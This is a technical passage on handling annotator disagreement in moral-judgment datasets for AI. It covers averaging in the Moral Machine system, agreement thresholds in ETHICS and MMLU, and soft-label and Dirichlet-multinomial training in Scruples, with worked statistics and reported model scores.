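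To test how much averaging changes the outcome, Noothigattu and colleagues compared their system's choices with the results of a vote among the individual models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This suggests that averaging changes little, but it doesn't show whether the individual models match the people behind them. With about 14 choices per person and 23 features, they probably don't match very well. In a simulation with ten features, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when each voter had made 30 choices, and 92.4% when each had made 100. Nobody could run this check on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in each new dilemma.

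Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 choices may be too few and that visitors may have been careless or badly informed. They also doubt whether a car should consider gender or profession at all. They meant the system as a last resort, for cases where neither engineering nor the law settles what to do.

### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how a minority fares when a system averages people's weights. They imagined two groups whose members all agree with one another, and looked only at dilemmas on which the groups disagree. Each group's weights form an arrow pointing in some direction, and the wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. If everyone answers honestly, then:

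share of disputes the minority wins = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

Averaging always gives the minority less than its 30% share, and the minority's share shrinks as the groups move apart, which is when it has the most at stake. Averaging is less fair than proportional influence but fairer than a majority vote on each dilemma, which is the rule most datasets use and would give the minority nothing.

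That advantage disappears if people answer strategically. When the groups are at 90°, the minority can raise its share of wins from 26% to 28% by exaggerating its differences with the majority. But if the majority also exaggerates, reporting weights about 25° from its true view on the side away from the minority, and the minority answers honestly, the average equals the majority's true view and the minority wins no disputes. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can do this whatever the minority reports. So whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could gain by changing its answers alone, the majority wins every dispute. A 30% minority can avoid this only if the groups disagree on more than about 86% of dilemmas, and then there is no stable outcome.

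The model is deliberately simple. Real groups disagree internally, and Moral Machine visitors picked outcomes instead of reporting weights, which makes it harder to exaggerate precisely. Crowd workers labelling a benchmark for a few cents also have little reason to exaggerate. Exaggeration is a more serious worry in a public survey when people know the results will determine how cars behave or who gets a kidney.

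Taking the median of each weight would stop individuals from gaining by lying, but in this two-group model the majority would then win every dispute, even when everyone was honest. Picking one person at random and following their weights also leaves nobody with a reason to lie, and it gives a 30% minority its way 30% of the time. Feffer and colleagues note the objection that this leaves momentous decisions to chance. Dietrich and List also proved that when three or more questions constrain one another, no rule that treats people equally and favours no set of answers can guarantee both consistent results and immunity to strategic answers.

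### How often this happens

No one appears to have published a count of contradictory majority labels in any moral dataset. Most datasets contain too few logically linked questions to produce one.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues came close to testing for majority cycles in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). They asked 289 people to choose between every pair of eight imaginary patients, who differed in age, drinking and history of skin cancer. Because each person made all 28 comparisons, majority cycles would be easy to look for. But they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent cycles, and didn't report whether there were any. In the other kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues measured whether individuals stuck to their choices and explicitly left aside the stability of the group's judgments.

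Evidence from outside ethics suggests that cycles are fairly rare. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of the elections had an option that beat every other one head to head, and the remaining 14% included ties as well as cycles. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) reports very few cyclic triplets in most of its data, which came from sources such as elections and ratings of jokes.

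Chance alone would produce some contradictions. If three judges tossed coins to answer the first two questions about the promise and then drew the conclusion that follows from their answers, the majority labels would conflict 9% of the time, or 15% with five judges. Three people who ranked three acts at random would form a cycle 6% of the time. Real moral opinions aren't random. Contradictions should be rarer than this if annotators differ mainly in strictness, but they could be more common where people reach the same verdict for different reasons, as Machidon and colleagues' annotators often did.

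## Keeping only the cases annotators agree on

Dataset makers can avoid choosing a label for contested items by setting an agreement threshold and dropping the items below it. ETHICS, the benchmark of everyday moral scenarios, was built this way with three different thresholds, and researchers have been testing models on the remaining items ever since.

### How ETHICS chose its items

Hendrycks and colleagues divided ETHICS into justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. For the short commonsense items, crowd workers wrote pairs of similar scenarios, one with a clearly wrong act and one without. In one pair, the speaker paints a room red, either with Alex's favourite paint or with Alex's blood. The rule for keeping an item depended on its type:

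| Type of item | Judges | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short commonsense scenario | Five crowd workers | At least four agree |
| Virtue item (does this behaviour show this trait?) | Three crowd workers | All three agree |
| Long commonsense scenario (a Reddit post) | Forum users | At least 100 votes, with at least 95% agreement |

The long scenarios come from the same forum as Scruples.

Any of these rules would have excluded the cancelled move, which split annotators three to two. Hendrycks and colleagues intended to exclude such cases. Their documentation rules out moral dilemmas, and they describe the task as predicting "widespread moral judgments".

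### What a four-of-five rule lets through

Five people are a small sample, so a contested item can pass by luck. If a share p of the population would answer "wrong", the chance that at least four of five annotators agree is:

P(item stays) = [p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)] + [(1 − p)⁵ + 5(1 − p)⁴p]

The first bracket is the chance of keeping the item with the label "wrong", and the second is the chance of keeping it with the label "not wrong". If the population is evenly divided, 12 of the 32 equally likely sets of answers pass, so the item has a 37.5% chance of being kept.

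| Population split | Stays under four of five | Survivors with the minority's label | Stays under three of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 37.5% | (no minority) | 25% |
| 60/40 | 42% | 21% | 28% |
| 70/30 | 56% | 6% | 37% |
| 90/10 | 92% | under 0.1% | 73% |

If an item that evenly divides people passes the agreement filter, its label is arbitrary. Items that split people 60/40 pass 42% of the time, and about a fifth of those that pass get the label most people would reject.

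Requiring all three annotators to agree lets fewer contested items through, but it discards more than a quarter of the items on which 90% of people agree. Requiring nine out of ten to agree would be better, because it would discard about as many of those clear items but let through only 2% of the evenly divided ones. However, ten annotators would cost twice as much as five.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether the four workers had to agree with the scenario's writer or only with one another. If they had to agree with the writer, an item on which opinion is evenly divided would pass half as often, about 19% of the time, but its label would still be one side's opinion.

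The number of contested items left after filtering also depends on how many were written in the first place. Suppose people are evenly divided on one item in ten, and 95% of them agree on each of the others. After filtering, about 4% of the items would be ones that evenly divide people. A model that always correctly predicted what most people think would get half of those wrong, so it would score about 98%. Small differences between models near the top of the scale might therefore mean very little.

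Some ETHICS labels look doubtful. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, discuss a hotel guest who claims to deserve a new room because the old one had a bug in it. The dataset labels this claim reasonable, but GPT-4 called it unreasonable. As they point out, the right label depends on whether the bug was a housefly or a bed bug.

### Why a hundred upvotes aren't a hundred judgments

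The rule for forum posts looks much stricter. If 100 people voted independently, a post that splits the population 90/10 would reach 95% agreement about 6% of the time. A short scenario with the same split passes 92% of the time. An 80/20 post would pass about once in 50,000 times, and a 60/40 post almost never.

Hendrycks and colleagues counted votes by adding up comment upvotes. If a comment clearing the poster gets 96 upvotes and one condemning the poster gets 4, the post has 100 votes and 96% agreement, even though only two people wrote a verdict. The other readers saw a verdict, often with an argument, before they voted. They may have upvoted a comment because it was funny or came early. One reader can also upvote several comments that reach the same conclusion.

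A simple model shows how much this could matter. A post has two comments, one on each side, that start with one vote each, and every later reader copies a vote picked at random from those already cast. Once there are 100 votes in total, every result from 99–1 to 1–99 is equally likely, so the post reaches at least 95% agreement about 10% of the time, and the winning side is decided by luck. Real readers don't just copy one another, so the true figure is presumably lower, but it could still be far higher than independent voting would produce.

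GPT-4's results on the posts are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Rodionov and colleagues tested it on 50 long scenarios. It matched 60% of the labels when they asked whether a normal American would consider the poster an "asshole", the forum's own word, and 78% when they asked whether the poster did the right thing. It matched 80% of the labels where Reddit users cleared the poster but only half of those where they condemned the poster. In one condemned post, someone living with their mother had asked their sister to answer the mother's texts after a fight. GPT-4 treated this as an attempt to help. Rodionov and colleagues suggest that Reddit users may be quick to condemn. With only 50 posts, each percentage could easily be off by ten points or more.

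### What the scores measure

A score on a filtered benchmark measures how a model handles uncontroversial cases. It can't show what the model would do with the cancelled move, because the filter is meant to remove cases like that.

What counts as uncontroversial also depends on who is asked. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the ETHICS labels with annotators in India, who agreed with them 93.9% of the time. This suggests that the labels don't just reflect local custom. However, the scenarios had already passed the filter, so the comparison leaves out the ones where people, and perhaps countries, differ most.

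In *JETHICS*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) had Japanese crowd workers write a new dataset modeled on the English one instead of translating it. The dataset labels it unacceptable to make a garlic stir-fry for your daughter's lunch before her date, or to sing the theme song of a children's cartoon at the end of a tearful graduation. GPT-4o judged both acceptable, but it still matched 94% of the commonsense labels.

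Three or four workers checked each Japanese item. On items about which of two situations brings more well-being, kappa was only 0.18. Takeshita and Rzepka argue that this low agreement doesn't compromise the dataset's quality because they excluded items with significant disagreement. But when people disagree this much, many items will pass such a small panel by chance, so filtering by agreement is least useful here.

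Scores on the English benchmark have risen a lot. The best model in the 2020 paper, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 59% on a harder set of commonsense items, where guessing gets 50%. In 2023, GPT-4 got 86% on 100 items sampled from the same set, scoring 95% on the short scenarios and 78% on the posts.

More recent results are mostly high, but they come from different samples and prompts:

- Machidon and colleagues collected new labels for 100 commonsense items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 91% of them, ChatGPT 5.2 matched 93% and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 94%. On justice items, the three matched 82% to 88%.
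- *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports 96% on commonsense items for Mistral 7B, a small model that scored 67% before the researchers applied a method for drawing out its judgments without human labels.
- *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gives Qwen3.5-27B F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.87 on the English justice and utilitarianism items. On one of those two sets, its score in Hindi was 0.13. That is so far below guessing that a problem with the translation or the answer format seems likelier than a different morality.
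- *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports only 67.4% for GPT-5 on 400 items from across ETHICS.

The GPT-5 result is odd because the same model got 98.8% on Moral Stories, another set of everyday scenarios. The virtue items may partly explain it. In that sample, 88.3% of them had the same label, and all three models in the study scored lower than a program that always gave that answer would have. For each virtue item, the model judges whether a trait fits a sentence about someone, which is partly a question of vocabulary. A model that applies a word like "modest" too broadly will lose marks without making a moral mistake.

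The justice items show that unanimity in a small panel is also weak evidence that a label is correct. In one, a seller says he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold him a nice truck. All three of Machidon and colleagues' annotators found this reasonable, but Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT didn't. A three-of-three rule would keep the item and count the models' answer as an error. A different panel might well have sided with the models.

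### The same labels in MMLU

ETHICS scenarios also appear in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. One subject, "moral scenarios", has 895 questions, each with two short scenarios. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) reprints one in which the speaker drives very fast on a racetrack in the first scenario and in the suburbs in the second. The model must pick one of four answers: both wrong, only the first wrong, only the second wrong, or neither.

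The question is which acts are clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020", so it is about what people in one country thought at one time. Someone who believed that Americans were badly mistaken in 2020 could still answer correctly. A correct label also stays correct when attitudes change, although it becomes less useful as a guide to what people think now.

The word "clearly" also matters, because the cancelled move isn't clearly wrong by ordinary standards if two people in five see nothing wrong with it. The right answer would then be "not wrong", even though most of the annotators condemned it. But the evidence for each label is still the opinions of a few crowd workers rather than a national survey.

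For a long time, models did badly on this subject. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios*, which collects results for 77 older open models, the best model scored 63% and many scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports a score of 46% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 75% on MMLU's questions about moral disputes.

Asking about two scenarios in each question lowers scores below the models' accuracy on single scenarios. A model that judges each scenario correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets both right only 81% of the time, and it must then choose the letter that matches its two verdicts. When older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo were given one scenario at a time, their accuracy rose sharply, mostly because the answer format was simpler. All these scores come from old or small models, so they are weak evidence about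 the best models of late 2026.

### The case for filtering

The best reason to filter out items annotators disagree on is that a test question needs a correct answer. Suppose annotators split evenly on 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and the labels for those items are arbitrary. Moral insight can't help a model match those labels, so its score on them is luck. Two equally good models' overall scores could easily differ by a percentage point by chance.

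Clear cases are also a sensible place to start. If a model labels painting a room in Alex's blood as acceptable, there is no need to test it on promises. Filtering for agreement removes badly written scenarios too.

There is some evidence that filtering helps in training as well. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, worked with tweets, news articles and Reddit comments in which annotators had marked moral concerns such as care or loyalty. They measured disagreement on each text by its entropy:

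entropy = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the annotators' labels that went to concern j. They removed the texts with the highest entropy, trained a classifier on 70% of the remaining texts and tested it on the other 30%. For comparison, they also removed the same number of texts at random.

Removing high-entropy texts clearly improved results on the tweets, helped slightly on the Reddit comments and made no difference on the news articles. The news results did not improve because each annotator had looked for only one assigned concern, so three people could highlight the same sentence for three different concerns without disagreeing. A sentence that only one person highlighted had an entropy of zero, even if that person had made a mistake.

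A second method improved results on all three collections. It compared each label with the labels on similar texts and dropped the ones that didn't fit, while keeping the text's other labels. This is more selective, but it could easily remove an unusual opinion as if it were an error.

### The case against it

Mokhberian and colleagues filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so they removed contested texts from the test too. A classifier that is right on 90% of clear texts and 60% of contested ones would score 84% on a test in which a fifth of the texts are contested. The same classifier would score 90% if the contested texts were removed. Removing texts at random doesn't make the test easier, so comparing the two methods can't show whether a higher score comes from better training or an easier test. A fairer experiment would filter only the training data and test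 every classifier on the same unfiltered texts.

The effect of filtering also depends on the size of the group that disagrees. Suppose that 4% of a population belongs to a religious minority whose members all object to some practice, and everyone else accepts it. The item passes a 95% threshold because 96% agree. It also passes a four-of-five rule more than 98% of the time, almost always with the label "not wrong". If the minority made up 40% of the population instead, the item would often be dropped. So an agreement threshold tends to remove items that divide large groups, while the items it keeps include those where a small group disagrees with nearly everyone else, and these usually get the majority's label. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that filtering could remove the contributions of particular groups, and suggest giving priority to keeping data from minorities.

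Filtering can also be hard to undo. Hendrycks and colleagues did not save the raw data behind ETHICS, so nobody can apply a stricter rule or study the items that were rejected. Keeping those items in a separate file would have taken very little effort.

### Finding the contested items

Setting contested items apart would be easier if they could be recognised without paying a hundred people to judge each one. Alongside the main benchmark, Hendrycks and colleagues collected roughly 1,000 forum posts on which agreement was between 40% and 60%, and tested whether models could tell them from clear ones. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) similarly separates 687 low-ambiguity scenarios from 680 high-ambiguity ones.

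The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen contested post as more doubtful than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gets 50% and perfect detection gets 100%. Models from 2020 got between 56% and 69%, so even the best would have put almost a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

*Will Annotators Disagree?* reports better results on a related task. Four annotators had marked the values, such as achievement or security, behind each argument in a set, and the researchers tried to predict where the four would differ. They compared two approaches: predicting each annotator's answers and checking whether the predictions differed, and training a model directly on whether the annotators had disagreed.

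| Approach | F1 |
|---|---|
| Predict each annotator, then compare | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Predict disagreement directly | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers balanced the data for the direct approach by adding paraphrases of the rarer kind of argument, which they couldn't do for the other approach. The annotators were also naming values, so a detector that works here might not work for verdicts about right and wrong.

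Another problem is that the detector learns from annotators' mistakes as well as their real disagreements, because an argument counted as divided if even one of the four annotators differed from the rest. If each annotator made a mistake 5% of the time, about 19% of the arguments on which they really agreed would count as divided. The researchers admit that their data mixes noise with real differences, and they suggest using the detector to decide which items need more annotations. That would suit a moral dataset too, whose maker could ask five people about most scenarios and use larger panels for those that look contested.

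## Using the distribution of judgments as the label

A dataset maker can keep the cancelled move's soft label, 0.6 "wrong" and 0.4 "not wrong", instead of discarding the example or labeling it simply "wrong". They can then train a model to predict that split. Most classifiers need almost no modification for this because they already produce a probability for each answer.

### The loss for a hard and a soft target

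During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the label, calculates a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the model to reduce it. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the share that the label gives to answer k, and qₖ is the model's probability for that answer. A majority label is a hard target, with all its weight on one answer, so the loss for the cancelled move is −log q, where q is the model's probability for "wrong". With the soft label, the loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

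| Model's probability for "wrong" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a case on which two people in five disagreed with the majority. The loss under the soft label is lowest at q = 0.6, and it becomes large if the model gives the minority's answer a probability near zero.

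Even a perfect prediction of the split on the cancelled move has a cross-entropy loss of 0.67, the lowest possible for that item. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, explain that cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the annotators' answers, which no model can reduce, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' shares. On an item where all five annotators agreed, a loss of 0.67 would be barely better than a 50/50 guess.

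### Scruples

Lourie and colleagues designed Scruples for this kind of training. It contains 32,766 anecdotes from the forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with 626,714 judgments from other users. Each judgment is one of five verdicts. These are their shares in a sample of 2,500 anecdotes:

| Verdict | Share of judgments |
|---|---|
| The author is in the wrong | 29.8% |
| The other person is in the wrong | 54.4% |
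| Everybody is in the wrong | 4.8% |
| Nobody is in the wrong | 8.9% |
| More information needed | 2.1% |

In one anecdote, the author has designed a 30-to-45-minute workout around a single machine in a gym that sometimes gets busy. Five users blamed the author, one blamed the other people, one blamed nobody and two wanted more information. The soft label is 0.56, 0.11, 0, 0.11 and 0.22, in the order of the table. A majority-style label would record only "the author is in the wrong" and omit the two requests for more information.

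The median anecdote has eight judgments, but the mean is about 19 because a few posts attracted thousands of comments. Lourie and colleagues used text-matching rules to find the verdicts and checked them by hand on 625 comments. The rules found 78% of the requests for more information and at least 86% of each other verdict, so the dataset probably undercounts people who withheld judgment.

A companion set, the Dilemmas, has 10,000 pairs of actions taken from the anecdotes' titles. For each pair, five crowd workers picked the less ethical action. All five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. They split three to two over whether it was worse to kick someone out of a hobby group for carrying a concealed gun or to press a date to try new foods. Lourie and colleagues paired the actions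 at random and suspect this made the comparisons harder, since often neither action is clearly worse.

### Two meanings of 0.5

A model may give "wrong" a probability of 0.5 for a post because people divided evenly on many similar posts in the training data. Or the post may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model has no good basis for predicting whether people will condemn the author.

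As Lourie and colleagues put it, an ordinary classifier's output of 0.5 could mean either a 50% chance that everyone picks an answer or a 100% chance that half of people do. If five new people judged the post, they would vote 5–0 or 0–5 in the first case and most often 3–2 or 2–3 in the second. In the second case, but not the first, a chatbot could fairly tell its user that opinion is divided.

### The Dirichlet-multinomial layer

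The last layer of a classifier produces a score zₖ for each answer. Normally a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it also throws away the total. Lourie and colleagues skip the division and keep the raw values:

αₖ = e^zₖ

These values define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to the ways the public could divide. Its mean for answer k is αₖ / S, where S is the sum of the α values. Softmax would have produced the same mean, so the new information is S, called the concentration. The larger S is, the more tightly the plausible splits cluster around the mean.

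If N people judge an item and Yₖ of them choose answer k, the probability of that vote is:

P(Y | α) = (N! / Π Yₖ!) × Γ(S) / Γ(N + S) × Π [Γ(Yₖ + αₖ) / Γ(αₖ)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the loss is −log P. (The formula printed in the Scruples paper has small errors in the first factor. They don't involve α, so they make no difference to which values of α fit best.)

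For example, one model produces α = (0.6, 0.4) for the cancelled move and another produces α = (60, 40). Both have a mean of 0.6 for "wrong", but they predict very different votes from five people:

| Votes for "wrong" | α = (0.6, 0.4) | α = (60, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 1% |
| 1 | 11% | 8% |
| 2 | 11% | 23% |
| 3 | 12% | 34% |
| 4 | 15% | 26% |
| 5 | 34% | 8% |

The first model leaves almost every result open and gives the most weight to unanimous votes. The second predicts a real division. For the actual 3–2 vote, the gamma functions reduce to simple products:

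- α = (0.6, 0.4): 10 × (0.6 × 1.6 × 2.6) × (0.4 × 1.4) / (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5) = 0.12, a loss of 2.15
- α = (60, 40): 10 × (60 × 61 × 62) × (40 × 41) / (100 × 101 × 102 × 103 × 104) = 0.34, a loss of 1.09

If the vote had been 5–0, the first model would have had the lower loss, 1.07 against 2.49. The soft-label loss is the same for both models, because it depends only on the mean. With the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, a high concentration lowers the loss only on the kinds of case where the model can predict the split.

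The concentration is hard to learn from a few votes, though. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, simulated items with known concentrations. The rank correlation between the true and estimated values was 0.20 with five votes per item and 0.41 with twenty. With one vote per item, the concentration can't be learned because the formula reduces to the mean. On real video clips of faces, with ten votes each, the method left accuracy almost unchanged and reduced calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.052 to 0.036.

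Wang and colleagues also warn that a low concentration can have causes other than a lack of evidence, such as poor video quality. On a forum, another cause would be copying. If users repeat the first commenter's verdict, similar posts will get lopsided votes in opposite directions, and the model will learn a low concentration even where private opinion is predictably divided.

### The best score anyone could get

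Even a model that predicted public opinion perfectly would miss some labels, because each label depends on which few people happened to answer. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the score of an oracle, an imaginary classifier that knows what share of the community would give each verdict but not which users commented. Their method is called BEST, for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus:

1. Assume that each anecdote has a true distribution of verdicts, and treat its judgments as random draws from that distribution.
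2. Fit a single Dirichlet distribution to the vote counts of the whole dataset, using the likelihood above. This is the prior, and it describes how common lopsided and divided anecdotes are.
3. For each anecdote, add its vote counts to the prior's α values. The result is a new Dirichlet distribution over what the anecdote's true split might be.
4. Draw one possible split for every anecdote, and score these splits against the real labels as if they were the oracle's predictions.
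5. Repeat the draw 2,000 to 10,000 times and average the scores.

Suppose the prior is (1, 1), which makes every split equally likely before anyone votes. The 3–2 vote on the cancelled move updates it to (4, 3), which gives a 66% chance that most of the population would answer "wrong". The oracle would therefore match the majority label on such an item only about two thirds of the time. After a 5–0 vote, it would match 98% of the time.

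Lourie and colleagues report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the different verdicts and so counts rare verdicts as much as common ones:

| | Anecdotes | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (BEST estimate) | 0.707 | 0.846 |
| One human | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Best model | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.161 | 0.342 |

The human score is too low a target for a benchmark. The label is the most common of several people's opinions, so a model that predicts opinions well can outscore any one person without having better moral judgment. The oracle's 0.707 is a more sensible target for the anecdotes, and it means that much of the gap between the best model's score and a perfect 1 cannot be closed.

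The models' scores are dated. The best model was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and Lourie and colleagues thought it struggled more with following long stories than with basic ethics. Today's models would presumably do much better, but if one scored well above 0.707, the most likely explanation would be that its training data included the forum's comments.

BEST itself assumes that people judge independently, that a Dirichlet distribution roughly fits the true splits, and that the number of judgments is unrelated to the verdict. In simulations, its estimates of the oracle's F1 were off by at most 3.1%, but the simulated voters were independent. On the real forum, the response form appears above other users' comments, so people can answer before reading them, but they don't have to. If people copied each other, votes would be more unanimous than their actual opinions, and BEST would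 overestimate the oracle's F1. Controversial posts also probably attract more comments, which would violate the third assumption.

### Majority, soft, count and Dirichlet training

Lourie and colleagues trained the same models in four ways. Besides majority labels, soft labels and the Dirichlet-multinomial layer, they tried count training, which treats every judgment as a separate example. These are RoBERTa's results on the data they used for development. Higher F1 is better, and lower cross-entropy is better:

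| Training | Anecdotes: F1 | Anecdotes: cross-entropy | Dilemmas: F1 | Dilemmas: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.278 | 1.043 | 0.757 | 0.578 |
| Soft | 0.346 | 1.027 | 0.764 | 0.570 |
| Count | 0.239 | 1.045 | 0.763 | 0.570 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 0.296 | 1.027 | 0.760 | 0.570 |

Count training did worse than majority labels on the anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues suspect the cause is uneven weighting, since a post with 1,000 judgments has 125 times the influence of a post with eight. With BERT, an older model, count training slightly beat majority labels but still had a higher cross-entropy than the other two methods.

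Plain soft labels did as well as the Dirichlet-multinomial layer on cross-entropy and better on F1. This isn't quite a fair test of the layer, because neither metric measures how well a model distinguishes public disagreement from its own lack of evidence.

All of these gains are small. Every pair in the Dilemmas has five judgments, so soft and count training are mathematically equivalent there, yet BERT scored 0.594 with one and 0.598 with the other. Tuning and luck can evidently produce a difference of 0.004, and soft labels beat majority labels by only about twice that. On the anecdotes, a program that always predicted the overall shares of the five verdicts would have a cross-entropy of roughly 1.13, compared with 0.735 for the oracle. RoBERTa closed only about a quarter of that gap, whichever label it learned from.

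### Results from 2025 and 2026

Few recent experiments use moral verdicts. In an experiment on texts that express moral values, Falk and Lapesa found that soft labels helped a model recognise divisive texts but slightly reduced its agreement with the majority. Results on other subjective tasks mostly favour soft labels, with some exceptions.

Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on 3,700 texts that people had rated for politeness, with an average of 6.7 ratings each. Switching from majority to soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution from 0.430 to 0.361, while accuracy stayed at 52%. On a task about what one sentence implies about another, with 100 judgments per item, the switch raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32% across three datasets, but the average calculated from their scores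 for each dataset is about 20%.

Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, compared models trained on soft labels with models trained on majority labels for hate speech, abusive language, irony and stance on controversial topics. The soft-label models came closer to the annotators' distributions on all four tasks. On hate speech, they also reached a macro F1 of more than 70 out of 100, compared with about 48 for the majority-label models. Labeling every post "not hateful" would have scored about 48, so the majority-label models had learned almost nothing. Soft labels prevented this failure, but a better-tuned majority-label model might also have avoided it.

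On abusive language, RoBERTa scored higher when trained on majority labels than on the distribution of judgments (61 to 49), but BERT scored lower (45 to 58). Muscato and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's result to the high agreement among annotators in that dataset. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because BERT had the opposite result with the same data.

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, had less success with soft labels alone. On Reddit comments that three to five people had sorted into 28 emotions, they tested three standard methods. Soft labels left the predictions slightly further from the annotators' distribution (a distance of 0.53 to 0.54) than majority labels did (about 0.52). So few answers spread over 28 options may be too rough a training target.

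Inoshita and Ueno's method, which averages many versions of the classifier, reduced the distance to 0.49 with either kind of label. But with soft labels, its calibration error against the majority answer was 0.193, about three times that of a plain classifier trained on majority labels. When people disagree, a model that matches the distribution of their judgments has to be less confident than one that only predicts the majority answer, so a developer has to choose which to aim for.

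*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) uses the closest recent method to the Scruples layer, a two-answer version of the Dirichlet-multinomial layer. Five annotators had judged whether each of 1,482 tweets about vaccination or immigration left part of its argument unstated. The layer predicted the spread of votes better than an ordinary classifier and had the same F1. Pastor and Oostdijk also varied the data, features and labels, but no fine-tuned model got much above an F1 of 0.67. When a vote is close, the majority verdict may be partly unpredictable even if a model can predict that the vote will be close.

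### How much three to eight answers can show

A 95% confidence interval shows how rough a soft label from a few answers is. It is a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges contain the true share. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives:

| Votes for "wrong" | Soft label | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.94 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.23 to 0.88 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
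| 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 0.31 to 0.86 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.69 |

The vote on the cancelled move could come from a population that mostly excuses the speaker or from one that overwhelmingly condemns them. A unanimous vote of five could come from a population in which 40% disagree. A typical Scruples anecdote has eight judgments, and if the vote is close, the interval is still more than 50 percentage points wide.

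This noise also affects scoring. If 60% of a population would answer "wrong", the share among five random people differs from 60% by an average of 17 percentage points. A model that correctly predicted 60% for every such question would still look wrong on most of the labels.

Some of the noise cancels out in training, because one item's label will be too high and a similar item's too low. A model that learns from thousands of items can therefore estimate the public's split better than any single label does. But it may instead memorise the share of votes each item happened to get. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested a remedy on photographs of animals and vehicles. On each pass through the data, they showed the model one actual vote per item, rotating through the votes, instead of the same soft label every time. Averaged over the votes, the loss is the same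 as with the soft label.

With ten votes per photograph, this reduced the cross-entropy against the full set of judgments from 0.579 to 0.537. The benefit was larger where the sampled votes were unrepresentative of the full set, and it disappeared when the model learned from all the judgments. Both methods then did far better than majority labels, with a cross-entropy of about 0.5 compared with 0.73. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran only five trials per setting with the smaller samples, and people disagree less about photographs than about promises. But the method needs nothing beyond the individual votes.

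### Who answered, and why they disagreed

More votes reduce sampling error, but they don't make the voters representative. If 60% of a forum's users condemn an act and 40% of the general public do, another thousand comments will only make the estimate of the forum's 60% more precise. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another and urge developers to consider the norms of the people who will use a system.

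A soft label also mixes moral disagreement with misreadings, and a model trained on it learns to reproduce both. A reliability model like Dawid and Skene's, which Skorski and Landowska used, could remove some of the errors. But it assumes each item has one correct answer, and it estimates the probability that an answer is correct rather than the share of people who chose it. If 100 people who are each right 60% of the time vote 60–40, the soft label is 0.6, while the reliability model gives the majority's answer a probability above 99.9%.

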